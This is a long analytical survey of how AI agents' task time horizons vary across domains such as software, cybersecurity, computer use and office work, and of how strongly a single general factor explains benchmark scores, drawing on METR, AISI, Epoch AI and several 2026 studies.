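No published study appears to have fitted a separate deviation for each agent in each domain to METR's results. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) treats SWAA, HCAST and RE-Bench as one collection of software and research tasks and compares it with other benchmarks. METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, so an outside researcher could do this analysis.

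HCAST is the only suite that would be much use, because its 157 tasks in the current collection cover all four domains and a wide range of lengths. The researcher would label each task family with a domain, then compare steps 2 and 3 of the ladder on held-out families.

Fitting each domain separately would work badly because each fit would have too few tasks. An attempt to use only METR's fully private HCAST tasks ran into this problem. Replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a METR researcher explained that cutting the original 170 tasks to 32 makes the error bars about √(170/32) = 2.3 times as wide. Leaving out SWAA also removes the agents from before GPT-4, which makes the error in the long-run trend about three times larger again. With so few tasks, it was hard to tell whether longer tasks were more difficult at all among those under an hour. A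 joint model loses less information because the domains can share a slope and an estimate of each agent's general ability.

A rough calculation shows how large the deviations would have to be to distinguish them from noise. Suppose the HCAST tasks divide evenly among four domains and noise gives each agent's domain horizon a standard error of one doubling. The 26 agents would provide about 72 independent deviations, after allowing for their general abilities and for each domain's shift and slope. With noise alone, the variance of these deviations would be 1, with a standard error of √(2/72) = 0.17. An observed variance above about 1.33 would be hard to attribute to chance. Subtracting the noise variance of 1 leaves 0.33, which gives a τ of √0.33 = 0.58 doublings, or a factor of 1.5 in human time.

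Because successive models from one developer are so alike, the 26 agents may be equivalent to only about ten independent ones. That would leave about 24 independent deviations, and τ would have to be about 0.76 doublings, or a factor of 1.7, to be detectable. METR's data could therefore probably show whether agents' domain horizons typically differ by a factor of two from what their general ability predicts, but a typical difference of 30% would be too small to detect.

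## How do horizons differ between software, cybersecurity, reasoning and other domains?

Time horizons differ between domains by a factor of up to about 100, but in most domains they have grown at similar rates. In early 2025, the leading models could often solve software and science problems that take people an hour or more, but they struggled with computer-use tasks that take people a few minutes. A single ability could still produce such gaps. Most studies follow only the best models in each domain, so they provide little evidence about whether agents rank in the same order across domains.

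### Recovering horizons from published scores

In July 2025, METR estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks, including mathematics contests, science questions, programming and computer use. METR combined published scores with estimates of how long the tasks take people, rather than running the agents again.

Some benchmarks have separate scores for easy, medium and hard tasks, which let METR estimate both a horizon and a slope. Others have only an overall percentage score, which isn't enough to estimate both, so METR assumed a slope of 0.6, roughly the average on its own suite. It then found the horizon at which the average predicted success rate across all tasks matched the agent's score. It also accounted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

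The assumed slope affects how fast horizons seem to grow. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes people 10 minutes and the best score rises from 20% to 80% in a year. With an assumed slope of 0.6, the horizon grows from 2 to 50 minutes, or 4.6 doublings. If the true slope is 1.2, the horizon grows only from 4.5 to 22 minutes, or 2.3 doublings, so the wrong slope would make progress look twice as fast as it was.

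METR saw this happen on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles whose true slope is much steeper than 0.6. The shortcut worked better on METR's own tasks. Its estimates there were usually within 25% of the original horizons and always within a factor of two.

Many of the human times were rough too. A METR researcher timed himself on 28 questions from MATH, a set of mathematics problems. For LiveCodeBench, he assumed that easy, medium and hard puzzles take about 8, 20 and 40 minutes, based on his own experience preparing for job interviews.

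### Early-2025 horizons outside METR's suite

METR's estimates describe the best systems of early 2025:

| Domain | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | 50–200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Computer use | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Not comparable | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Not meaningful | None |

Computer use was about two years behind software and reasoning. A horizon 50 times shorter than 100 minutes is 2 minutes, but that figure is a poor guide to current agents because the horizon would have reached almost an hour by October 2026 if it had kept doubling every four months.

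Poor tools may explain part of the gap. Inaccurate mouse clicks appeared in more than 75% of a sample of failed attempts on OSWorld, a benchmark in which most agents work from screenshots. But horizons were also short on WebArena, where agents can read a web page's underlying structure instead of looking at an image. Clicking would be a second ability only if agents with the same software horizon differed greatly in how well they did it.

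For self-driving, METR used crowdsourced records of how far Tesla's Full Self-Driving system travels before a person takes over. It converted distance to time by assuming 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. If failures occur at a constant rate, the 50% horizon is the average time between them multiplied by ln 2, so a car that averages 100 minutes between failures has a horizon of 69 minutes.

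The slow progress in driving is weak evidence of a second ability, because the systems that drive cars are not the ones that write software. No agent has a horizon in both domains, so we can't check whether agents rank in the same order in each. METR also thinks that Tesla's competitor Waymo is probably far ahead, in which case the 20-month doubling time describes Tesla's product rather than the best available technology.

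In video understanding, a video's length only weakly predicts whether a model will answer questions about it correctly. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than 2 minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending this trend gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, far longer than any video in the benchmark.

To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding the effect of video length, METR ran OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from another benchmark, which marks the parts of each video needed for the answer. Each doubling in the length of those parts lowered the model's success rate by less than one percentage point, and the confidence interval included zero. A person can skip through a video, so its length is not the time a person needs to answer, and measured human times might predict success better.

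### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from public software projects. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every 70 days on these problems, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks. Both are sets of software tasks, so unequal growth rates don't necessarily come from differences between domains.

Kwa and colleagues suggest the time annotations could be responsible. The annotators estimated how long each problem would take an engineer who already knew the code. Someone new to a project may spend most of a short task finding the right file, so these estimates could understate human time more for easy problems than for hard ones.

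This would stretch the time scale. Suppose two problems take an outsider 20 and 80 minutes, but the annotators put them at 5 and 80 minutes. The annotated times are four doublings apart instead of two, so the horizon of an agent that improves enough to move from the easier problem to the harder one would seem to grow twice as fast.

### Cybersecurity

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, measures cybersecurity horizons at 80% reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that, as of February 2026, these horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results at the same reliability over roughly the same period.

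The difference between these rates is too small to be informative. Leaving out any one model puts AISI's estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, a range that includes METR's figure. AISI's previous estimate, from November 2025, was 8 months, so a few new models cut it almost in half. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have since performed well above both trends.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, measured cybersecurity horizons at 50% reliability. It used 291 tasks, with time estimates calibrated by ten professionals, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*. An earlier estimate by Peters (2025), in *Extending Cyber Task Horizons*, was much lower. These are the main results:

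| Source | Reliability | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | 50% | 6 minutes for the best models | About 5 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026, reported by Clark | 50% | 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.7 months since late 2024 |

The results from AISI and Lyptus are compatible when compared at the same reliability. On METR's tasks, 50% horizons are four to six times as long as 80% horizons. If that ratio also holds for AISI's tasks, Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 64 to 96 minutes. At AISI's rate of growth, that would rise to between two and three hours by the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, close to Lyptus's 3.2 hours.

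Lyptus's estimate of 3.2 hours is much too far above Peters's estimate of 6 minutes for progress alone to explain the difference. At one doubling every 5.7 months, a 6-minute horizon would have grown to only about 16 minutes in eight months. Peters had relied heavily on AI assistance to estimate the human times. In the discussion of *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025), Peters also agreed that using the fastest team's time in hacking competitions as the reference could have contributed significantly to the low result. Typical experts would take longer than the fastest team, so using their times would give a longer horizon on the same tasks.

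Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, nearly four times its cybersecurity horizon in the Lyptus study. But METR gives agents enough computing power for their performance to level off, while the Lyptus study limited them to two million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Raising that limit to ten million lengthened the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The token limit alone could account for most of the gap between software and cybersecurity.

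AISI also limits agents to 2.5 million tokens, because without a limit they succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate their horizons. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at the six tasks rated at eight hours or more. AISI has few measured human times for these tasks, so the latest cybersecurity horizons are as uncertain as the latest software horizons.

### One scale for five sets of tasks

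*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) fitted a single ability to results from several domains. It combined METR's original 170 tasks with four other benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (hacking competitions), MLE-bench (machine learning competitions) and GDPval (professional work from 44 occupations). It used the two-parameter IRT model, which does not use how long the tasks take humans.

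They then compared these difficulties with human times on METR's tasks. A straight line in log time explained 81% of the variation in difficulty, and each unit of difficulty corresponded to a 2.26-fold increase in human time. Using this line, Liu and colleagues predicted how long the tasks in the other benchmarks would take people:

| Benchmark | Comparison with human time |
|---|---|
| METR's tasks | Straight line fitted directly, R² = 0.81 |
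| SWE-bench Verified | Predictions mostly follow four broad time categories |
| Cybench | R² = 0.45, with 92.3% of predictions within a factor of two |
| MLE-bench | No human times to compare |
| GDPval | No comparison with human times |

The two figures for Cybench can both be correct if the tasks take people fairly similar times, because the predictions can then be close even though the line has little variation to explain. Liu and colleagues excluded tasks that no model solved, which probably removed many of the longest ones.

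Cybench's human times also come from the fastest team. If one line fits both these times and METR's, tasks that take a typical security expert an hour are easier for agents than METR's one-hour tasks. The Lyptus results suggested the opposite, at least under a tight token limit.

The link between the benchmarks is weak because few models were tested on more than one of them. Of the models with METR results, six also had SWE-bench results, only GPT-4o had Cybench results, and none had results on GDPval or MLE-bench. The statistical model can place METR's tasks and GDPval on one scale only through other agents and benchmarks, and only by assuming that the same ability determines success in all of them.

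When Liu and colleagues removed 70% of the results, their new estimates of task difficulty still had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the originals. This stability doesn't show that the tasks measure a single ability, because a model that averaged two abilities could be just as stable.

The model also gives each agent the same 50% horizon in every domain by construction, because an agent has an even chance on any task whose difficulty equals its ability. Its doubling time of about six months therefore can't show that horizons grow equally fast in different domains. At 80% reliability, the horizons of the best models do differ:

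| Benchmark | 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| MLE-bench | 1.1 hours |
| METR's tasks | 54 minutes |
| SWE-bench Verified | 44 minutes |
| GDPval | 20 minutes |

The short horizon on GDPval comes partly from its shallow slope, which averages 1.10 on the model's scale, compared with 3.92 on METR's tasks. The scoring may contribute to this, because inconsistent judgements would make the slope shallower. Liu and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro, one of the models under test, to judge the answers without giving it expert answers for comparison.

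### Labour-market tasks

The time a task takes a person predicts AI success much less well in ordinary office work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested 41 language models on more than 12,000 examples of tasks from a US government database of occupations. People with experience in each occupation estimated how long the tasks would take a person and judged whether a manager would accept the models' answers without edits.

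On average, the models passed 60% of the time. A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans lowered the log-odds of success by only 0.27, a slope of about 0.08 per doubling. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same curve to METR's data, a tenfold increase lowered the log-odds by 1.08. In its study of nine benchmarks, METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if most models had a slope below 0.25.

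With such a flat curve, a horizon depends almost entirely on the success rate used to define it. The 50% horizon would be more than 100,000 times as long as the 80% horizon, compared with four to six times on METR's tasks. Small changes in the data also change the horizon greatly. A preliminary version, which Clark summarised, put the 50% horizon of the best models in mid-2024 at three to four hours. In the July 2026 revision, those models succeeded on 60% of 1.5-hour tasks, which implies a 50% horizon of nearly 50 hours.

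The flat curve also explains why horizons in this study doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's original estimate of seven months. Multiplying doublings per year by the slope gives the yearly improvement in the log-odds of success, which is about 0.36 for the office tasks and about 1.03 for METR's tasks, using a slope of 0.6 and the seven-month doubling time. The office horizon grew faster even though the models' log-odds of success improved only about a third as quickly. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates.

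The slopes were clearly negative in about half of the 22 job families, with estimates from −0.14 to −0.39 per tenfold increase in time. In the others, including legal work and healthcare support, they were indistinguishable from zero. Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount at every task length.

These curves are much flatter than METR's even for computer and mathematical jobs, which had a slope of only −0.29, so a difference in domain does not explain the gap. The kind of task is a likelier cause. Each task had to fit into a self-contained description of about 150 words, and the models could reply with at most 700 words. A person might need ten hours for the real job because they have to open files, talk to colleagues and correct mistakes, but the models did not have to do most of that. METR's agents have to work through many steps, and an error in any of them can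 make the attempt fail.

Errors in the workers' time estimates would also flatten the curve. But Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR's data, and they consider errors that large implausible.

### What parallel and unequal trends can show

Parallel trends, such as those in software and computer use, fit step 1 of the ladder of models, which has one ability and a constant shift in difficulty between domains. But several abilities could also produce parallel trends, because METR's trend lines include only models that set a new record in their domain. Suppose one developer always leads in software, another always leads in computer use, and both improve at the same rate. The records would rise in parallel even though the two developers' agents would rank in opposite orders in the two domains.

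Unequal growth rates are just as ambiguous, because they fit either one shared ability or separate ones. Suppose horizons double every 20 months in one domain and every 4 months in software. If both domains depend on the same ability, the slower one would have an m of 0.2, where m is the term in step 2 of the ladder that sets how fast a domain's horizons grow with ability. A separate ability that improved a fifth as fast would produce the same two trend lines.

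Models that are ahead of or behind the trend could help distinguish between these explanations. Suppose a new model's software horizon is two doublings above the trend for its release date. If one ability determines both horizons and m is 0.2, the model's horizon in the slower domain should also be 0.4 doublings above that domain's trend. If being ahead in one domain does not predict being ahead in the other, and noise does not explain why, the horizons depend on at least two abilities.

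*Think Fast* (2026) tested language models that had to answer without first writing out their reasoning, and found that their time horizons grew at different rates in different kinds of tasks. Across 43 benchmarks, horizons doubled every 246 days in mathematics and science and every 387 days in language and reasoning, with other categories in between. The paper describes these estimates as highly noisy because each category contains only part of the data. As SWE-bench Verified showed, a difference this large can also come from inaccurate figures for how long the tasks take humans.

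### Do agents change order between domains?

None of these studies directly tests whether agents with longer horizons in one domain also have longer horizons in the others. The closest thing to a reversal in the order of models is a disagreement between two overall rankings. Liu and colleagues rank Claude Opus 4.5 above Gemini 3 Pro, while Epoch AI, a research group that combines scores from many benchmarks, ranks Gemini 3 Pro first. Liu and colleagues suspect the choice of benchmarks explains the difference.

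Their results table supports this. Opus 4.5 had results only on SWE-bench, while Gemini 3 Pro also had results on Cybench, GDPval and MLE-bench. Opus 4.5 may therefore be better at software and Gemini 3 Pro better at other things, as with agents P and Q. But the rankings also use different statistical methods, and the lead in either could be smaller than its margin of error.

AISI later found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), did about as well on cybersecurity tasks as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out four months earlier. A similar lag in software would fit a single ability, while a much longer one would suggest uneven abilities.

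Existing data could support a better test. Epoch AI ran many of the same models on science questions, contest mathematics and SWE-bench Verified, using a standard procedure for each benchmark. METR estimated horizons from these scores, so an analyst could check whether the models rank in the same order by horizon on all three. The labour-market ratings would allow a similar check on success rates. There are an average of 67 ratings for each combination of model and job family, enough to measure a 60% success rate with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Because each worker rated five models' answers to the same task, the analyst could also adjust for some workers being stricter than others.

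## How strong is the general factor across benchmarks?

AI models that score well on one benchmark usually score well on others, and a single general factor accounts for most of the differences between models. Part of this factor reflects release date, because newer models tend to be better at everything. But a strong general factor remains after researchers adjust for release date or model size.

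Benchmark scores cover more domains than METR's tasks, including mathematics, science questions and reading long documents. Each score is an average over many questions, so it hides how a model does on single tasks, but it also contains much less luck. Suppose any two questions have a correlation of only 0.16 across models. The average scores on two sets of 100 such questions then have a correlation of

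100 × 0.16 / (1 + 99 × 0.16) = 0.95

Narrow peculiarities average out in the same way, but a strength that extends across a whole benchmark does not. Benchmark scores are therefore good for finding broad abilities, though they make models look more uniform than results on single tasks would.

### Agreement between benchmarks

Ilić and Gignac (2024) were among the first to report a general factor in a large group of language models. They analysed 591 models on twelve tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests, according to Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026). Their general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

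In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) also found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. They then gave ten recent models tests adapted from neuropsychology. In one, a model has to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes it has ruled out. When the boxes appeared only as an image, the models' scores ranged from 0 to 1. Adding text to the image raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 0.63 to 0.99. Scores on the new tests correlated positively with scores on the standard benchmarks, but the models' trouble with images shows that a general factor across the usual benchmarks can fail to reflect important weaknesses.

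If models had separate abilities in mathematics and coding, scores on two mathematics benchmarks should correlate more strongly than scores on a mathematics benchmark and a coding benchmark. Epoch AI compared benchmarks from its public database and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them. (Its notes on method swap the two figures, but Epoch describes the correlation between categories as slightly lower.) If the general factor produces the 0.68 and each category adds the other 0.11, the general factor accounts for 0.68/0.79, or 86%, of the common variance. That is above the suggested threshold of 70% to 80% for treating a test as having one dimension. The estimate is rough because some pairs of benchmarks had only about five models in common.

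### Twelve benchmarks, one factor

Zhu used scores from a public leaderboard on 6 July 2026. Artificial Analysis, the company behind it, runs each benchmark in the same way for every model. Four of the twelve benchmarks represent paid or agentic work:

- GDPval, the collection of professional tasks
- Terminal-Bench v2.1, in which a model works through a computer's command line
- τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, in which it uses software tools to help a simulated user

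The other eight benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. 96 model configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one reasoning setting, so the same model can appear more than once.

Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. The work benchmarks correlated almost as strongly with the academic ones as with each other. The first principal component explained 79.4% of the total variance. Parallel analysis, which compares the eigenvalues with those from tables of random data, retained only one factor. Zhu had chosen this rule before collecting the data. He concludes that the work benchmarks do not form a factor of their own.

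A single factor accounts for all the common variance by definition, so Zhu extracted three to measure how dominant the first was. The first accounted for 74.5% of it. This share depends a good deal on the method, rising to 90.2% when Zhu counted each model only once and to 94.5% with rank correlations.

After adjustment for release date, all four work benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same one of the three factors. But parallel analysis did not support extracting three factors, and the shared factor correlated at 0.67 with one of the others.

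Zhu then tested whether several factors predict scores better than one overall index. Zhu hid the scores on each work benchmark in turn and predicted them from the other eleven benchmarks. The plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance among models left out of the fitting, and three factors explained 81%. Using three factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (confidence interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. Three factors also predicted seven of the other eight benchmarks better than the average did.

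These figures come from ridge regression, which predicts a score from a weighted sum of the inputs and discourages large weights. Another linear method gave almost the same improvement. But with two methods that combine many decision trees, using the three factors increased the error by 0.18 and 0.23. Decision trees approximate a straight line with a series of steps, which is hard to do well with 96 configurations and several inputs. The tree methods also predicted less accurately than ridge regression when they used only the average. The reversal may therefore reflect the methods more than the models' abilities, but it still weakens the evidence for several factors.

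### Why the two tests disagree

A second factor has to be large to pass parallel analysis, so a real but modest second ability would almost certainly have failed this test in Zhu's data. Even a small second factor can improve predictions, though. The twelve eigenvalues add up to 12, and the first was 9.53, which left 2.47 for the other eleven. The second had to exceed 1.57, or 64% of that remainder, and it was only 0.91.

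A comparison with one-factor data would give a lower threshold. If all twelve benchmarks measured one ability equally well, the last eleven eigenvalues would average 0.22, and chance would rarely push the largest of them much above 0.4. The observed 0.91 therefore suggests that the benchmarks do not all measure one ability equally well. There may be a second ability, or one or two benchmarks may have a lot of variation that the others don't share. τ²-Bench and IFBench, which tests whether models follow instructions, are candidates because both stood apart when Zhu grouped the benchmarks by correlation.

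The better predictions do not prove that there is a second ability, either. A plain average gives every benchmark equal weight, though some may measure general ability much better than others, so an index with better weights could predict better even if there is only one ability. Zhu's predictions from the first of the three factors alone explained just 11% of the variance, but they are not a fair test of a single index, because Zhu's scores for each factor leave out much of what the three have in common.

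Some of the improvement could also come from having similar benchmarks among the predictors. When Zhu hid Terminal-Bench v2.1, the predictors still included a harder set of terminal tasks, and when he hid τ³-Banking, they still included τ²-Bench. The three factors can give more weight to these similar benchmarks than a plain average can. Zhu notes that a stricter test would hide all four work benchmarks at once.

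### Release dates can create a general factor

Unrelated skills can look like one ability if they all improve over time. Suppose coding and reading images are unrelated skills, and developers release four models each year with these scores:

| Model | Year 1: coding, images | Year 2: coding, images | Year 3: coding, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good at both | 30, 30 | 50, 50 | 70, 70 |
| Better at coding | 30, 10 | 50, 30 | 70, 50 |
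| Better at images | 10, 30 | 30, 50 | 50, 70 |
| Weak at both | 10, 10 | 30, 30 | 50, 50 |

Within each year, coding and image scores are uncorrelated. Across all twelve models, though, their correlation is 0.73 because both scores rise from year to year. The yearly averages for each score are 20, 40 and 60, which have a variance of 267, and the variance within each year is 100. Only the yearly averages contribute to the covariance, so the correlation is 267/(267 + 100) = 0.73.

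If twelve benchmarks each measured a different skill of this kind, the first component would explain (1 + 11 × 0.73)/12, or about 75%, of the variance, nearly as much as in Zhu's data. A large first component is therefore weak evidence for one underlying ability when the models come from different years. The pattern could also change if developers stopped working on images, because coding scores would keep rising without image scores.

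Subtracting each year's average would remove all the correlation in this example. Zhu made a similar adjustment by fitting a straight-line trend over time to each benchmark and analysing what remained. Release date explained about half the variance in the general factor. After the adjustment, the first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the confidence interval for the fall ran from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, so the data are consistent with anything from no fall to a large one. Parallel analysis still retained one factor.

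Krakauer's results support the same conclusion. The 19 models in that analysis had scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science and general knowledge. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark's scores. Removing the release-date trend reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between benchmarks remained positive and averaged 0.71. That average would have been near zero if the five skills had been as unrelated as coding and images in the example.

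Comparing models from the same period avoids the problem without fitting a trend. Krakauer found that the first component explained 77% of the variance among seven models released between April and September 2024. Progress within those six months is unlikely to explain so large a share. The share was 92% among seven models from the preceding year or so, and Krakauer argues that models became more specialised as developers adopted different methods. With only seven models in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

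### Model size

Models released in the same month can still differ greatly in how much developers spent on them. In the invented example, the three columns could instead represent small, medium and large models from one year. Larger models would be better at both skills, and the correlation would again be 0.73.

Kearns tested this with 4,395 models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of language and reasoning puzzles. One part involves tracking objects as people swap them, and another involves recognising sarcasm. The average correlation between parts was 0.64. After Kearns removed the effect of model size, measured by number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the average correlation fell to 0.48. The first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% of the total variance to 49%.

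These figures only partly support Kearns's view that the dominant factor measures size, because much of the agreement remains. Parameter count explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in each part, and it doesn't capture other things that improve models across the board, such as more or better training data. Those could explain some of the remaining agreement, but so could a general ability that isn't simply a matter of size.

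In Kearns's thesis, the first factor's share of the common variance falls from 72% in the basic model to 41% in the one that includes parameter count. The fall cannot be credited to parameter count, because the second model also rescales the scores, spreading out those near the top and bottom, and rescaling alone lowers the share to 41%. In Zhu's data, a similar rescaling raised the first factor's share to 91.8%, so these shares are hard to compare between studies that treat the scores differently.

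The number of models also affects how many factors are found. Parallel analysis retained five factors in Kearns's data, or six after adjusting for size, but only one in Zhu's. With thousands of models, random tables have much smaller chance correlations, so weaker factors can pass the test. The two studies also differ in their puzzles and population of models, so their counts do not contradict each other.

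### How well a general index predicts time horizons

A general index combines many benchmarks into one capability score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one for 179 models from 38 benchmarks. Their equation gives each model a capability C and has the form of the two-parameter IRT model, but uses the average score on a whole benchmark instead of success on one task. Scores were available for less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, so many models have few benchmarks in common. Ho and colleagues state that one number cannot fully describe a model's capabilities, and they cite an Epoch analysis that found a second component in much the same data.

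Epoch publishes a regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. At that rate, the 20-point gap between these two models would correspond to four doublings, or a time horizon 16 times as long. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model can score low even if it is very capable in its own domain.

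Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability, C, and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. They used about 60% of the models for the fit and the rest to check it, and report an R² of 0.85. Single benchmarks predicted the horizon less well, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning that its predictions were worse than guessing the average, even though its software tasks are much like METR's.

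Their line gives a horizon in minutes of exp(3.69C − 4.58), so each 0.19 units of capability doubles the horizon. It can be checked against METR's January 2026 values:

| Model | Capability | Predicted horizon (minutes) | METR's horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 1.60 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 | 60 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 214 |

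All four predictions are within METR's confidence intervals. This is a loose check, because those intervals are wide and earlier measurements of some of these models may have helped determine the line.

Shared release dates could produce much of this agreement. Epoch points out that METR's results run from a version of GPT-2, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. If the index and the horizon had nothing in common except a trend over time, the R² between them would be the product of the R² that each has with release date. No published study appears to report how well release date alone predicts the horizons of the same models, but a calculation shows what the answer would imply:

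| Variance in each measure explained by date | R² from date alone | Correlation left after adjusting for date |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.22 |

If release date explains 70% of the variance in both measures, the index contains a good deal of information about which models are more capable than their release dates predict, but it adds very little if date explains 90%. A figure near 90% is plausible because METR's models span more than six years.

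A high correlation between the index and METR's horizon after adjusting for date still wouldn't show that one ability is enough to explain the scores. Both measures average over several kinds of work, and two such averages can agree closely whether the work depends on one ability or several.

Comparing only models released within a few months of each other would at least remove the shared trend, but noise in the horizon estimates would limit the R² that any index could reach. METR's recent estimates have standard errors of about half a doubling. If the true horizons of these models had a standard deviation of one doubling, even an index that tracked true horizons perfectly could reach an R² of only 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.80.

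## Which further abilities appear, and is agentic work one of them?

Once researchers account for the general factor, the next difference they find between AI models is often in how well they do on agentic tasks relative to other benchmarks. The evidence that agentic work is a separate ability is modest. Even if it is, a single time horizon could still describe it, because nearly all of METR's tasks longer than a minute require an agent. A single horizon would be misleading if agents had different strengths within agentic work, and few studies have looked for that.

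### Epoch's second component

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component explains about half the variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar, so it is close to an average of all the benchmarks. The second component contrasts two groups of benchmarks. These are its largest weights:

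| Benchmark | Kind of task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Computer use | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Computer use | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Questions about simple physics in pictures | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

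Epoch calls this component "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest scores on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five with the lowest scores are all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and two versions of GPT-4o.

A model can get a high score by being good at agentic tasks or by being bad at vision and mathematics. The seven weights give a score of 0.89 to a model that is average on the four agentic benchmarks and one standard deviation below average on the other three. A model that is one standard deviation above average on all seven gets only 0.58, although it is the better agent. GPT-5's low score therefore doesn't mean it is bad at agentic tasks.

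SWE-bench Verified also requires an agent, but it is not among the benchmarks with the largest weights on the second component. That component has more to do with computer use and simulated workplaces than with the software work that makes up much of METR's suite.

Epoch included benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. It estimated each missing score by averaging the scores of the five models with the most similar results, giving the closest models more weight. If the models closest to a Claude model are mostly other Claude models, its estimated scores will reflect their strengths and weaknesses, and a few lopsided results could look like a consistent pattern.

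The second component is only borderline significant in parallel analysis, so chance could produce one about as large. Filling gaps also creates correlations, so a fair comparison would use random tables with the same gaps, filled in the same way. However, parallel analysis may be understating a real but modest second ability, as it may have done in Zhu's data.

Epoch treats the component as weak evidence, but notes that it fits Anthropic's focus on agentic coding. The result suggests that Claude models from 2024 and 2025 shared an unusual profile. A DIF test between developers could check this. The result is much weaker evidence for an agentic ability that distinguishes models in general, because the ten models at the extremes come from only two developers and several are successive versions of the same model.

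### A model with four abilities

An extension of Epoch's index, published in September 2026, gives each AI model four abilities instead of one. It is a compensatory model, because a non-compensatory version failed to converge on a solution. The developers of the extension also included nine groups of people, from average humans to committees of experts, as additional test-takers. They named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most:

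| Ability | Typical benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and VPCT, puzzles that most people find easy |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and FrontierMath |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index, which consist of long tasks |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA and BoolQ, which many models have nearly mastered |

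The developers compared versions with different numbers of abilities by estimating how well each predicts scores left out of the fitting. They measured this by summing the logarithms of the probability densities that each version assigns to the actual scores. The total for four abilities was about 1,000 higher than for one (standard error 33) and 191 higher than for three (standard error 14), where higher means better prediction.

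Some of this gain must come from including people. Average people solve most ARC-AGI puzzles, and skilled people without specialist training score near chance on GPQA, while many AI models fail most ARC-AGI puzzles and score well above chance on GPQA. No single ability can produce both patterns. The developers' own one-ability index excluded eight benchmarks that people find easy, but the one-ability version in this comparison had to fit them.

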